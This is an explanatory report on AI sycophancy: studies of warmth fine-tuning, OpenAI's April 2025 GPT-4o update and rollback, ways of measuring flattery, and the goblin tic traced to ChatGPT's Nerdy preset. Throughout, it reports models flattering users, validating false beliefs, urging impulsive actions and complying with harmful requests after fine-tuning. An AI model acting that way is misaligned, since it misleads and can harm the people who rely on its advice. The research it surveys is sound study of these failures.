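The gap was 10 points or more in about a third of the 90 combinations (five models, 18 versions), and most of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32b. The range therefore seems to describe the worse combinations, and 7.43 is the better figure for an ordinary question. GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the study, mostly lost between 2 and 8 points. That is still a lot for a model that makes few mistakes, since its error rate on plain questions rose from about 8% to 12%.

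The effect of sadness also depended on the model. Compared with a plain question, a sad user greatly widened the gap for Qwen-32b and both Llama models but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

### What the controls rule out

To check whether fine-tuning had damaged the models in general, Ibrahim and colleagues tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Scores changed little, except that Llama-8b fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. The larger models had evidently kept their general knowledge and their ability to calculate.

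The models also refused openly harmful requests about as often as before, unlike the models that other researchers trained on lists. This may be because roughly a sixth of the selected conversations contained refusals, which the researchers included so that the models wouldn't learn to stop refusing.

The rate at which models declined to answer test questions, a different kind of refusal, did change. The preprint reports that refusals on MedQA fell from 633 to 50 out of 14,000 for Llama-70b and from 708 to 56 for Llama-8b. This is a change in response type, since the two models began answering medical questions they used to decline. It also slightly biases the comparison, because the researchers left refusals out of the MedQA error rates. If the declined questions were hard ones, the original models avoided some errors that the warm models made. But this affects about 5% of the medical answers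 from two models, so it can explain only a small part of the overall gap.

Response length also explains little of the increase in errors. Warm responses averaged 734 characters and the original models' responses 877, and the error rate was 0.32 points lower for each additional 100 characters. The 143-character difference would therefore account for about half a point. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found an increase of 6.99 points.

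To separate the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning in general, they trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a "cold" style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. Training on these conversations therefore does not by itself damage a model. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o, because its cold version needed a lower learning rate to train stably.

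In the last control, the researchers put the warmth instructions into a system prompt instead of training the models. According to the preprint, this alone lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70b's accuracy rose by 4.4 points on plain questions and fell mainly when the user expressed sadness or anger along with a false belief.

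### Warmth or the training data

The cold-trained models are an imperfect control because a cold style is not neutral. Concise, direct answers suit a quiz, and Llama-70b gained 7 points on plain questions after cold training. That benefit could have hidden any damage from training on the old ChatGPT conversations. The study lacks a comparison with a model trained on the same conversations with their original answers.

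Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the data on a larger scale, with 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, and trained three models of about eight billion parameters each on either the original answers or warm rewrites. The table gives the change in accuracy on the three question sets that both studies used to test factual knowledge.

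| Model | TruthfulQA: original answers / warm | TriviaQA: original answers / warm | MedQA: original answers / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9 / −9 | −2 / −6 | −2 / −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −3 / −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −3 / −2 | −14 / −5 | −10 / −9 |

On average across the table, training on the original answers lowered scores by 6.3 points and training on the warm ones lowered them by 5.9, so warmth added nothing to the loss. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the data and the tests, since ShareGPT consists of long conversations and the tests consist of single questions. Fraser and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their model's performance dropped far less after training on its own answers than on somebody else's.

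But the new study does not show that the first one was wrong. Ibrahim's warm Llama-8b lost almost nothing on plain questions, while Shi's lost 3 to 9 points, probably because it was trained on ten times as many conversations. Shi and colleagues also tested no large models, and the choice of conversations does not yet explain the contrast between warm and cold for Qwen-32b and Llama-70b. Their sycophancy test could hardly have detected a deterioration, because all three models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time before training.

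A second experiment used 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, with every answer in a warm style. This time accuracy on the same three question sets stayed within 3 points of the original. Practice may partly explain this, since the examples came from the training portions of existing test collections. But honesty scores fell on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as its belief. They dropped from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek.

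Another version of this data matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when a user was seeking agreement, and warm for emotional support. After this training, the three models scored 42%, 51% and 62% on MASK, and all were more honest than after uniformly warm training. Both versions used the same prompts, so the choice of conversations is unlikely to explain the difference. This result counts against the paper's title, although in the ShareGPT experiment the warm models scored higher on MASK than those trained on the original answers.

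Users' emotions also affected these models differently from those in Ibrahim's experiments, where sadness had widened the gap between the warm and original Llama models. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to medical reasoning questions, the untrained Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. The uniformly warm Llama's accuracy fell only from 53% to 49%.

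The two groups also disagree about the warmth score. Shi and colleagues had people rate pairs of responses for empathy, and SocioT Warmth picked the more empathetic one in only 31% of cases, which is worse than chance. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 80%. Empathy is not quite the same as warmth, and Ibrahim's human raters did find the trained models warmer, so the result mainly casts doubt on finer uses of the score, such as deciding at which epoch a model has become warm enough.

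On this evidence, warmth probably causes errors when it is mostly validation and the user is wrong or upset, while much of the loss of accuracy on plain questions in small models comes from the training data. Someone could test this by training the larger models on the original ShareGPT answers and asking them the questions with sadness and false beliefs added.

### Warm answers that still disagree

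In ordinary supportive dialogue, friendly users get friendly, agreeable answers, so a model trained on it has few chances to learn to disagree warmly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement to the training data, such as the responses of skilled therapists.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried something similar to protect refusals in four models with three to eight billion weights. Training on EmpatheticDialogues, a common collection of supportive conversations, raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B complied with harmful requests from 40% to 75%, and also raised the rate for two other models. Training on ShareGPT answers rewritten by Ibrahim's warm method raised the rate for two of the four models. Warmth training can weaken refusals after all, at least in small models and with a different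 set of harmful requests.

To fix this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages as blunt and sceptical, and the model's replies as warm and calming. Rewriting only the users' messages recovered much of the safety but lost the gain in warmth. Rewriting both sides reduced harmful compliance below its starting level in all four models and left them warmer than before.

The scoring deserves some caution. When asked how best to torture someone, one of the new models apologized, said it was not quite sure what the user meant, and invited more detail. The reply gave no help, but a person would be unlikely to call it a clear refusal. Cheung and Yang also did not test whether the models would correct a user's false belief. Scores on MMLU fell modestly.

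Anthropic has described a similar tension in its own models. *Protecting well being of users* reports a test in which newer models continued real conversations where an older Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes the differences to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back, which users could find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus.

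Yet in simulated conversations that started from scratch, all three models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1. A model may therefore avoid starting to flatter a user but fail to stop once the conversation contains flattery. Anthropic later added training data on giving personal guidance, and Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked about relationships. The improvement extended to other subjects, so training on one kind of conversation can also improve a model's behavior in others.

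### Checking the data with persona vectors

All these studies measured the damage after training. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, proposed a check that developers can run before training. It uses a persona vector, which represents a trait such as sycophancy. Developers build this vector much like the JSON vector, from answers with and without the trait.

To screen training data, the developer feeds each example through the untrained model and compares it with the model's own answer to the same prompt:

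Δ = (1/N) Σ ⟨a(x_i, y_i) − a(x_i, y′_i), u⟩

Here x_i is a prompt, y_i the answer in the training data and y′_i the model's own answer. The function a gives the average activations over an answer, and u is the persona vector scaled to length 1. If Δ is clearly positive for the sycophancy vector, training on the data will probably make the model more sycophantic. In Chen's experiments with two small open-weight models, Δ predicted well how strongly a trait appeared after training. During training, a developer can measure how far the model's activations have moved along the same vector. These shifts also correlated strongly with changes in behaviour.

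A researcher could use the check to help resolve the dispute over warmth by computing Δ for both the original ShareGPT answers and the warm rewrites. A rise in the sycophancy score only for the rewrites would suggest that the warm tone is the cause, while a high score for both would suggest that the conversations are.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) shows how hard persona-vector scores can be to interpret. For each of seven facts, the study projected two kinds of training data, labelled instructed-false and immersive-false, onto eight persona vectors in Qwen3.6-27B. The instructed-false data scored significantly higher than the immersive-false data on sycophancy for all seven facts, on dishonesty for four and on manipulativeness for three. It scored lower on evil and callousness. The researchers considered sycophancy the hardest of these signals to read as a sign of the misalignment they were studying,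 and they did not expect the same pattern in data written another way.

They also point out that the method detects only traits chosen in advance. A developer who screened warm training data only for sycophancy would get no warning that a model might stop declining medical questions.

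## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's main account of what went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, and their account differs in places from OpenAI's. They describe a user who jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and received the reply that it "has potential".

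### What went into the update

OpenAI had added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff separately tested many small changes to the training process, combined them into one model, and evaluated that model for launch. The training consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, with reward signals for whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users liked it.

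For the April update, engineers built many candidates with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Staff called the eventual winner HH. It combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

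Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on the ratings in this way before, since it had been collecting them for years. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, had described thumbs ratings as something the company normally used to teach its models. OpenAI may have used them before in another form, but neither post explains the difference.

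### How an added reward changes the winner

Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a plan with a serious flaw, and the model writes two replies during training. The accurate reply points out the flaw and the agreeable one praises the plan. The primary reward gives the accurate reply 0.8 and the agreeable one 0.6. Users' ratings favour the agreeable reply, 0.9 to 0.3. All these numbers are invented. If ratings carry a share w of the total weight, the combined reward is

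R = (1 − w) × primary + w × ratings

This gives 0.8 − 0.5w for the accurate reply and 0.6 + 0.3w for the agreeable one. The two are equal when w is 0.25.

| Weight on ratings | Accurate reply | Agreeable reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The accurate reply has the higher primary reward in every row, but training favours the agreeable reply once ratings carry more than a quarter of the weight.

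Reward signals, like lines in a system prompt, can look harmless separately but do damage together. Suppose the ratings carry only 15% of the weight, and a second new signal, also with 15%, scores the two replies the same way. With either signal alone, the accurate reply wins by 0.725 to 0.645. With both, which together carry 30%, the agreeable reply wins. Memory and fresher data are not reward signals, so in the real update they must have acted differently, perhaps by helping the model predict what a particular user wanted to hear.

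A small difference in reward can have a large effect on behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning in which the probability of a reply y after training is

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(βR(y)) / Z

Here p₀ is the probability before training, β is how strongly training favors high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the model is equally likely to give either reply before training, and β is 50. The trained model gives the agreeable reply 12% of the time if ratings have 20% of the weight, and 88% of the time if they have 30%. In both cases, the two rewards differ by only 0.04.

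Shapira and colleagues also show that this amplification depends on how undecided the model was before training. If it almost never agreed with a false claim, training has little to amplify. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. A developer would presumably first need a reliable way to recognise false beliefs, since a penalty on all agreement would also penalise the model for confirming true ones.

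OpenAI called its causal explanation an "early assessment" and gave neither the weights nor an ablation of the separate changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company concluded more firmly that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Later research makes the suspicion about memory more plausible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages in which a user made a doubtful or false claim. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A long stretch of unrelated analytical text lowered the rate slightly, so the extra length was not the cause. A past conversation raised the rate even when it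 came from a different invented user. However, ChatGPT's memory in 2025 may have worked quite differently from these profiles.

### Why the release checks missed it

The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

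OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it called a "vibe check". Some of them said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If managers already knew about the fault and launched anyway, a better test would not have helped much.

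The safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user. A sycophantic model can pass such tests because its sycophancy appears when an ordinary person says something mistaken or unwise. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It reserved red-teaming and tests of catastrophic capabilities for frontier models and risky new products, which probably did not include a personality update to an existing model.

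In the A/B test, which covered a small number of users, people preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. OpenAI also compared thumbs ratings, but these were weak evidence because the update had added the same kind of rating to the training reward. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups through flattery would have scored well on them.

OpenAI then weighed the good metrics against the testers' unease and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

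### From launch to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.

Willison published a comparison of the two prompts. The old one instructed GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one instructed it to be warm but honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The old wording had looked like the obvious cause, and an OpenAI employee had at first encouraged this reading by writing that the original system message had had unintended effects. The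 wording resembles the instruction to reflect a post's tone that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour a few months later.

On Monday 28 April, OpenAI started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the earlier model back overnight, and paying users were to get it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

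The version that OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It publicly described GG as giving "more balanced responses". GG may have been more balanced than HH, but OpenAI had no release evaluation that could have shown how sycophantic GG was.

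### The promised reforms

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It said it would give spot checks more influence, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. It had not announced the April changes in advance because it expected them to be fairly subtle. In the earlier statement, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities.

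Outsiders can check some of this. OpenAI's release log now lists changes that the company might once have made without announcing them, such as an update of 10 February 2026 intended to make GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone". They can much less easily tell whether a tester's objection has since stopped a launch.

OpenAI published a sycophancy evaluation when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had scored responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where a lower score is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests with real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

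These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not publish the grading instructions or say what a score of 0.052 means in practice. It had also trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score. If the graders used in training and evaluation missed the same kinds of sycophancy, the results would make the model look less sycophantic than it is. Outside tests that define sycophancy differently are therefore more informative than further improvement on OpenAI's own scale.

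### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Some users protested that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. According to OpenAI (2026), some of these subscribers said they needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company used this feedback in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with personality presets and more ways to adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

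OpenAI was still under commercial pressure. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that users were not connecting with the safer model, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also updated ChatGPT that month, retraining its replies to people in distress.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Free users had no access to it, so that figure understates its popularity among those who could choose it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could have been hundreds of thousands of people. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) describes users grieving on Reddit, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some tried to recreate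 the model. By October 2026, others had filed at least 13 lawsuits over harm they attributed to GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

### How researchers have measured sycophancy since

Most tests count some form of agreement but differ in what they compare it with. A study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, published in Science in March 2026, used human answers as the baseline. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, requests for advice and accounts of things people had done. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely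 to apologize*.

In the same study's tests on 2,405 people, even a single sycophantic answer about a conflict made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, yet they preferred the sycophantic models. Making the tone of the answers more neutral while keeping the content made no difference, one of the researchers said in WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users, says new study* (2026). This is compatible with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training for warmth can increase sycophancy. A warm style may change the content of a model's answers, which then does the harm. A provider therefore cannot fix the problem merely by making a model sound less effusive.

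Counting agreement is a weak measure of sycophancy because users are often right. In one of its tests, *SyPS* (2026) labels a response sycophantic if it agrees with the user's assumption-laden statement. This rule is easy to apply, but it works only if a good adviser would dispute those statements. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead had an automated judge consider whether the user's claim was valid, then rate the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the response failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. On 99 unseen examples, the judge matched the experts' verdict 92.9% of the time.

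Tests in mathematics avoid much of this difficulty. Garattoni's *IAs dizem o que o usuário quer ouvir, revelam testes* describes an experiment in Zurich in which researchers planted small errors in 504 problems. GPT-5 accepted the errors in 29% of cases and produced calculations to make the answer work. This was the lowest rate among the models tested, and DeepSeek 3.1 had the highest, at 70%. The test partly measures competence, because a model could accept a false premise after failing to detect the error, which is not sycophancy.

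The evidence on more recent versions of ChatGPT is encouraging but limited. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. In September 2026, for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed only in part. When the journalist took the opposite view in a new conversation, ChatGPT replied, "Broadly, yes. But I'd qualify it." One pair of questions proves little, and the answers may differ because the second view has better support. But asking from both sides can reveal whether a model adjusts its answer to the user, even when a question has no agreed right answer.

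### Should a provider train on user ratings?

Users' ratings contain information that a provider would struggle to get elsewhere. OpenAI still considered the signal useful after the rollback, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users are well placed to notice unnecessary refusals, lecturing and answers that miss the point. They also forced the rollback, because the company's own evaluations had looked good and only feedback and usage after launch showed how badly the model was behaving.

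Goedecke argued at the time that developers complaining on Twitter did not represent most of OpenAI's users, and that the average user might well love the validation. The A/B results suggest this was at least partly right. Users' ratings conflicted with users' complaints, and OpenAI had to decide which to rely on.

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward models for agreeing with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this explanation on three public datasets of people's choices between responses. They calculated a margin, which is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

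| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about moral or personal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Of the three, Chatbot Arena is the closest to thumbs ratings in a live product, because real users vote for whatever they like. But its voters strongly preferred agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, though they may also have liked those responses for other reasons, such as better writing. This result still supports OpenAI's suspicion about its own ratings more than the averages do.

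Leaving out users' ratings would not be enough to prevent sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in a later stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The study does not rule out users' ratings as a cause of the April update's sycophancy, since none of these models learned from ratings in a live chat product. The results may help explain why GG was also sycophantic.

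Automated judges can introduce the same bias as users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because they were likely to make a judge prefer agreement. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with instructions that played those values down. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

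OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily sounds right, but it needs a measure that flattery does not improve. How often people return would not work, because HH did well on that too. A company could ask users weeks later whether a piece of advice had turned out well, though few would answer and some would defend a bad decision. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how preference data is distributed across valid and invalid claims, and rebalancing it before training. A provider using thumbs ratings would have to judge separately whether each user was right, since the rating records only whether the user liked the answer.

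## ChatGPT's Nerdy personality and the spread of goblins

The thumbs-up reward of April 2025 shaped ChatGPT's default behaviour, so it affected nearly everyone who used the product. OpenAI later used another reward to train one optional personality, Nerdy, and its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins even to people who had never chosen Nerdy. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". The habit was mostly harmless, but OpenAI took about four months to connect it to Nerdy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation.

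### What a personality preset consists of

A personality preset is a style that a user picks from a menu in ChatGPT's settings. When GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the menu offered Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Cynical and Nerdy, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1 Model With New Personalization Options*. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that the model had the same capabilities under every preset. According to OpenAI's help page, a preset does not change the safety rules and shouldn't affect output such as code or a draft email. Saved memories and instructions in the conversation can weaken or override a preset.

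A preset includes a system prompt. In the one for Nerdy, OpenAI told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures. Developers can give their own products a personality with such instructions alone, as OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* explains. For Nerdy, OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, with the Nerdy prompt in place and a reward signal for responses that suited the personality. Such training presumably makes a model keep to a style more reliably than a prompt would.

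### Tracing the goblins to a reward

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time.

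With GPT-5.4, in early 2026, the increase was larger, and this time OpenAI found that the creatures were especially common among users of Nerdy. The preset produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the rate of mentions per response was higher under Nerdy by a factor of

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

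The prompt accounts for part of this, since a model told to be playful will use more playful metaphors. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. But mentions of goblins had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training contributed.

Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to search responses that models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared the rewards of responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards of those that contained neither. The Nerdy reward stood out, favouring the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The responses with creature words may also have been livelier in other ways, but this hardly matters for training, because reinforcement learning makes a high-scoring response more likely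 as a whole, including words that didn't contribute to its score.

A reward for Nerdy responses does not by itself explain why goblins appeared in ordinary ones, so OpenAI counted mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. They grew by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, as one would expect if training had changed something the two share. Suppose training raises the model's score for the token "goblin" by the same amount δ under every prompt. As long as the token stays rare, its probability is multiplied by about exp(δ) everywhere. If δ is 1.1, the probability roughly triples, for example from 1% to 3% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. The word becomes more common in ordinary responses too, though it remains far more common in Nerdy ones.

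### How reused outputs can amplify a tic

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. The reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins, and reinforcement learning makes these responses more frequent. Staff then reuse some of the model's responses, including ones that mention goblins, as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the examples no longer include the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to mention goblins without it.

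Even a mild preference can quickly make goblins common this way. Suppose 1 response in 100 mentions a goblin, and the selection process is twice as likely to keep such a response as any other. About 2% of the selected examples then mention a goblin, and a model that imitates them perfectly will do so at the same rate. Each further round doubles the odds again, so five rounds raise them from 1:99 to 32:99, or about 24% of responses. A real training set also contains much other material, which would slow the growth.

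OpenAI has evidence for parts of this loop. It found that the reward gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and that these mentions increased in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt. It also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The same search identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy preset, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the preset.

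OpenAI infers that the Nerdy reward also caused the goblins outside the Nerdy personality, and introduces this conclusion with the words "taken together, the evidence suggests". Some other reward might have favoured colourful metaphors under every prompt and produced the same parallel growth. An ablation would test this directly by training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and counting the goblins in ordinary responses. OpenAI published no such comparison and did not say how many of the fine-tuning examples came from earlier models. Its explanation is still the most likely one, given how strongly the creatures clustered in Nerdy responses.

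### Four repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before anyone found the cause. When employees tried that model in Codex, they noticed the goblins at once, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's system prompt.

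The instruction, which Willison (2026) quotes in full, prohibits talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that it appeared twice in the prompt. Wired reported the instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

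An instruction works only where the system prompt contains it, so a developer who used GPT-5.5 with a different prompt would have got the model without this correction. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines deleted, for users who wanted the creatures back. This makes sense only if the tendency was still in the weights. Retraining can reduce the tendency under any prompt, but it takes longer, requires a good idea of the cause, and can change other behaviour.

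An instruction may also fail to override what a model has learned. In an experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuning taught the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request when it had no system prompt. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests lowered the acceptance rate from 100% to 26.2%. The original model accepted none, with or without that prompt. (The models had to answer with a single word, "accept" or "refuse", so these figures describe decisions and not the help given.)

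### Experiments on leakage between prompts

Zhao and colleagues also recreated the goblins. They had Qwen3-4B answer thousands of ordinary requests using the first line of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include a goblin. They then fine-tuned models on these answers under various system prompts and counted goblins in responses to new requests. The table shows how the result depended on earlier training. The figures for training under a system prompt are averages over three such prompts.

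| Goblin training | Mentions under the chosen system prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Only under the chosen system prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under the chosen one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A model trained only under one of these prompts almost never mentioned goblins outside that prompt. But if the model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, further training under a specific prompt raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits OpenAI's feedback loop. Once reused examples have taught the model to mention goblins by default, more Nerdy training could make it mention them more often for all users.

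The 0.4% could be a large relative increase, since an untrained model probably mentions goblins in far fewer than one in 250 responses to ordinary requests. OpenAI reported proportional growth, which can be large even when the absolute rate stays small, so the 0.4% is not necessarily evidence against its claim that the Nerdy reward leaked directly.

The choice of training prompt also mattered. After goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%. The other prompts included a noir detective, a journalist and OpenAI's instruction against mentioning creatures.

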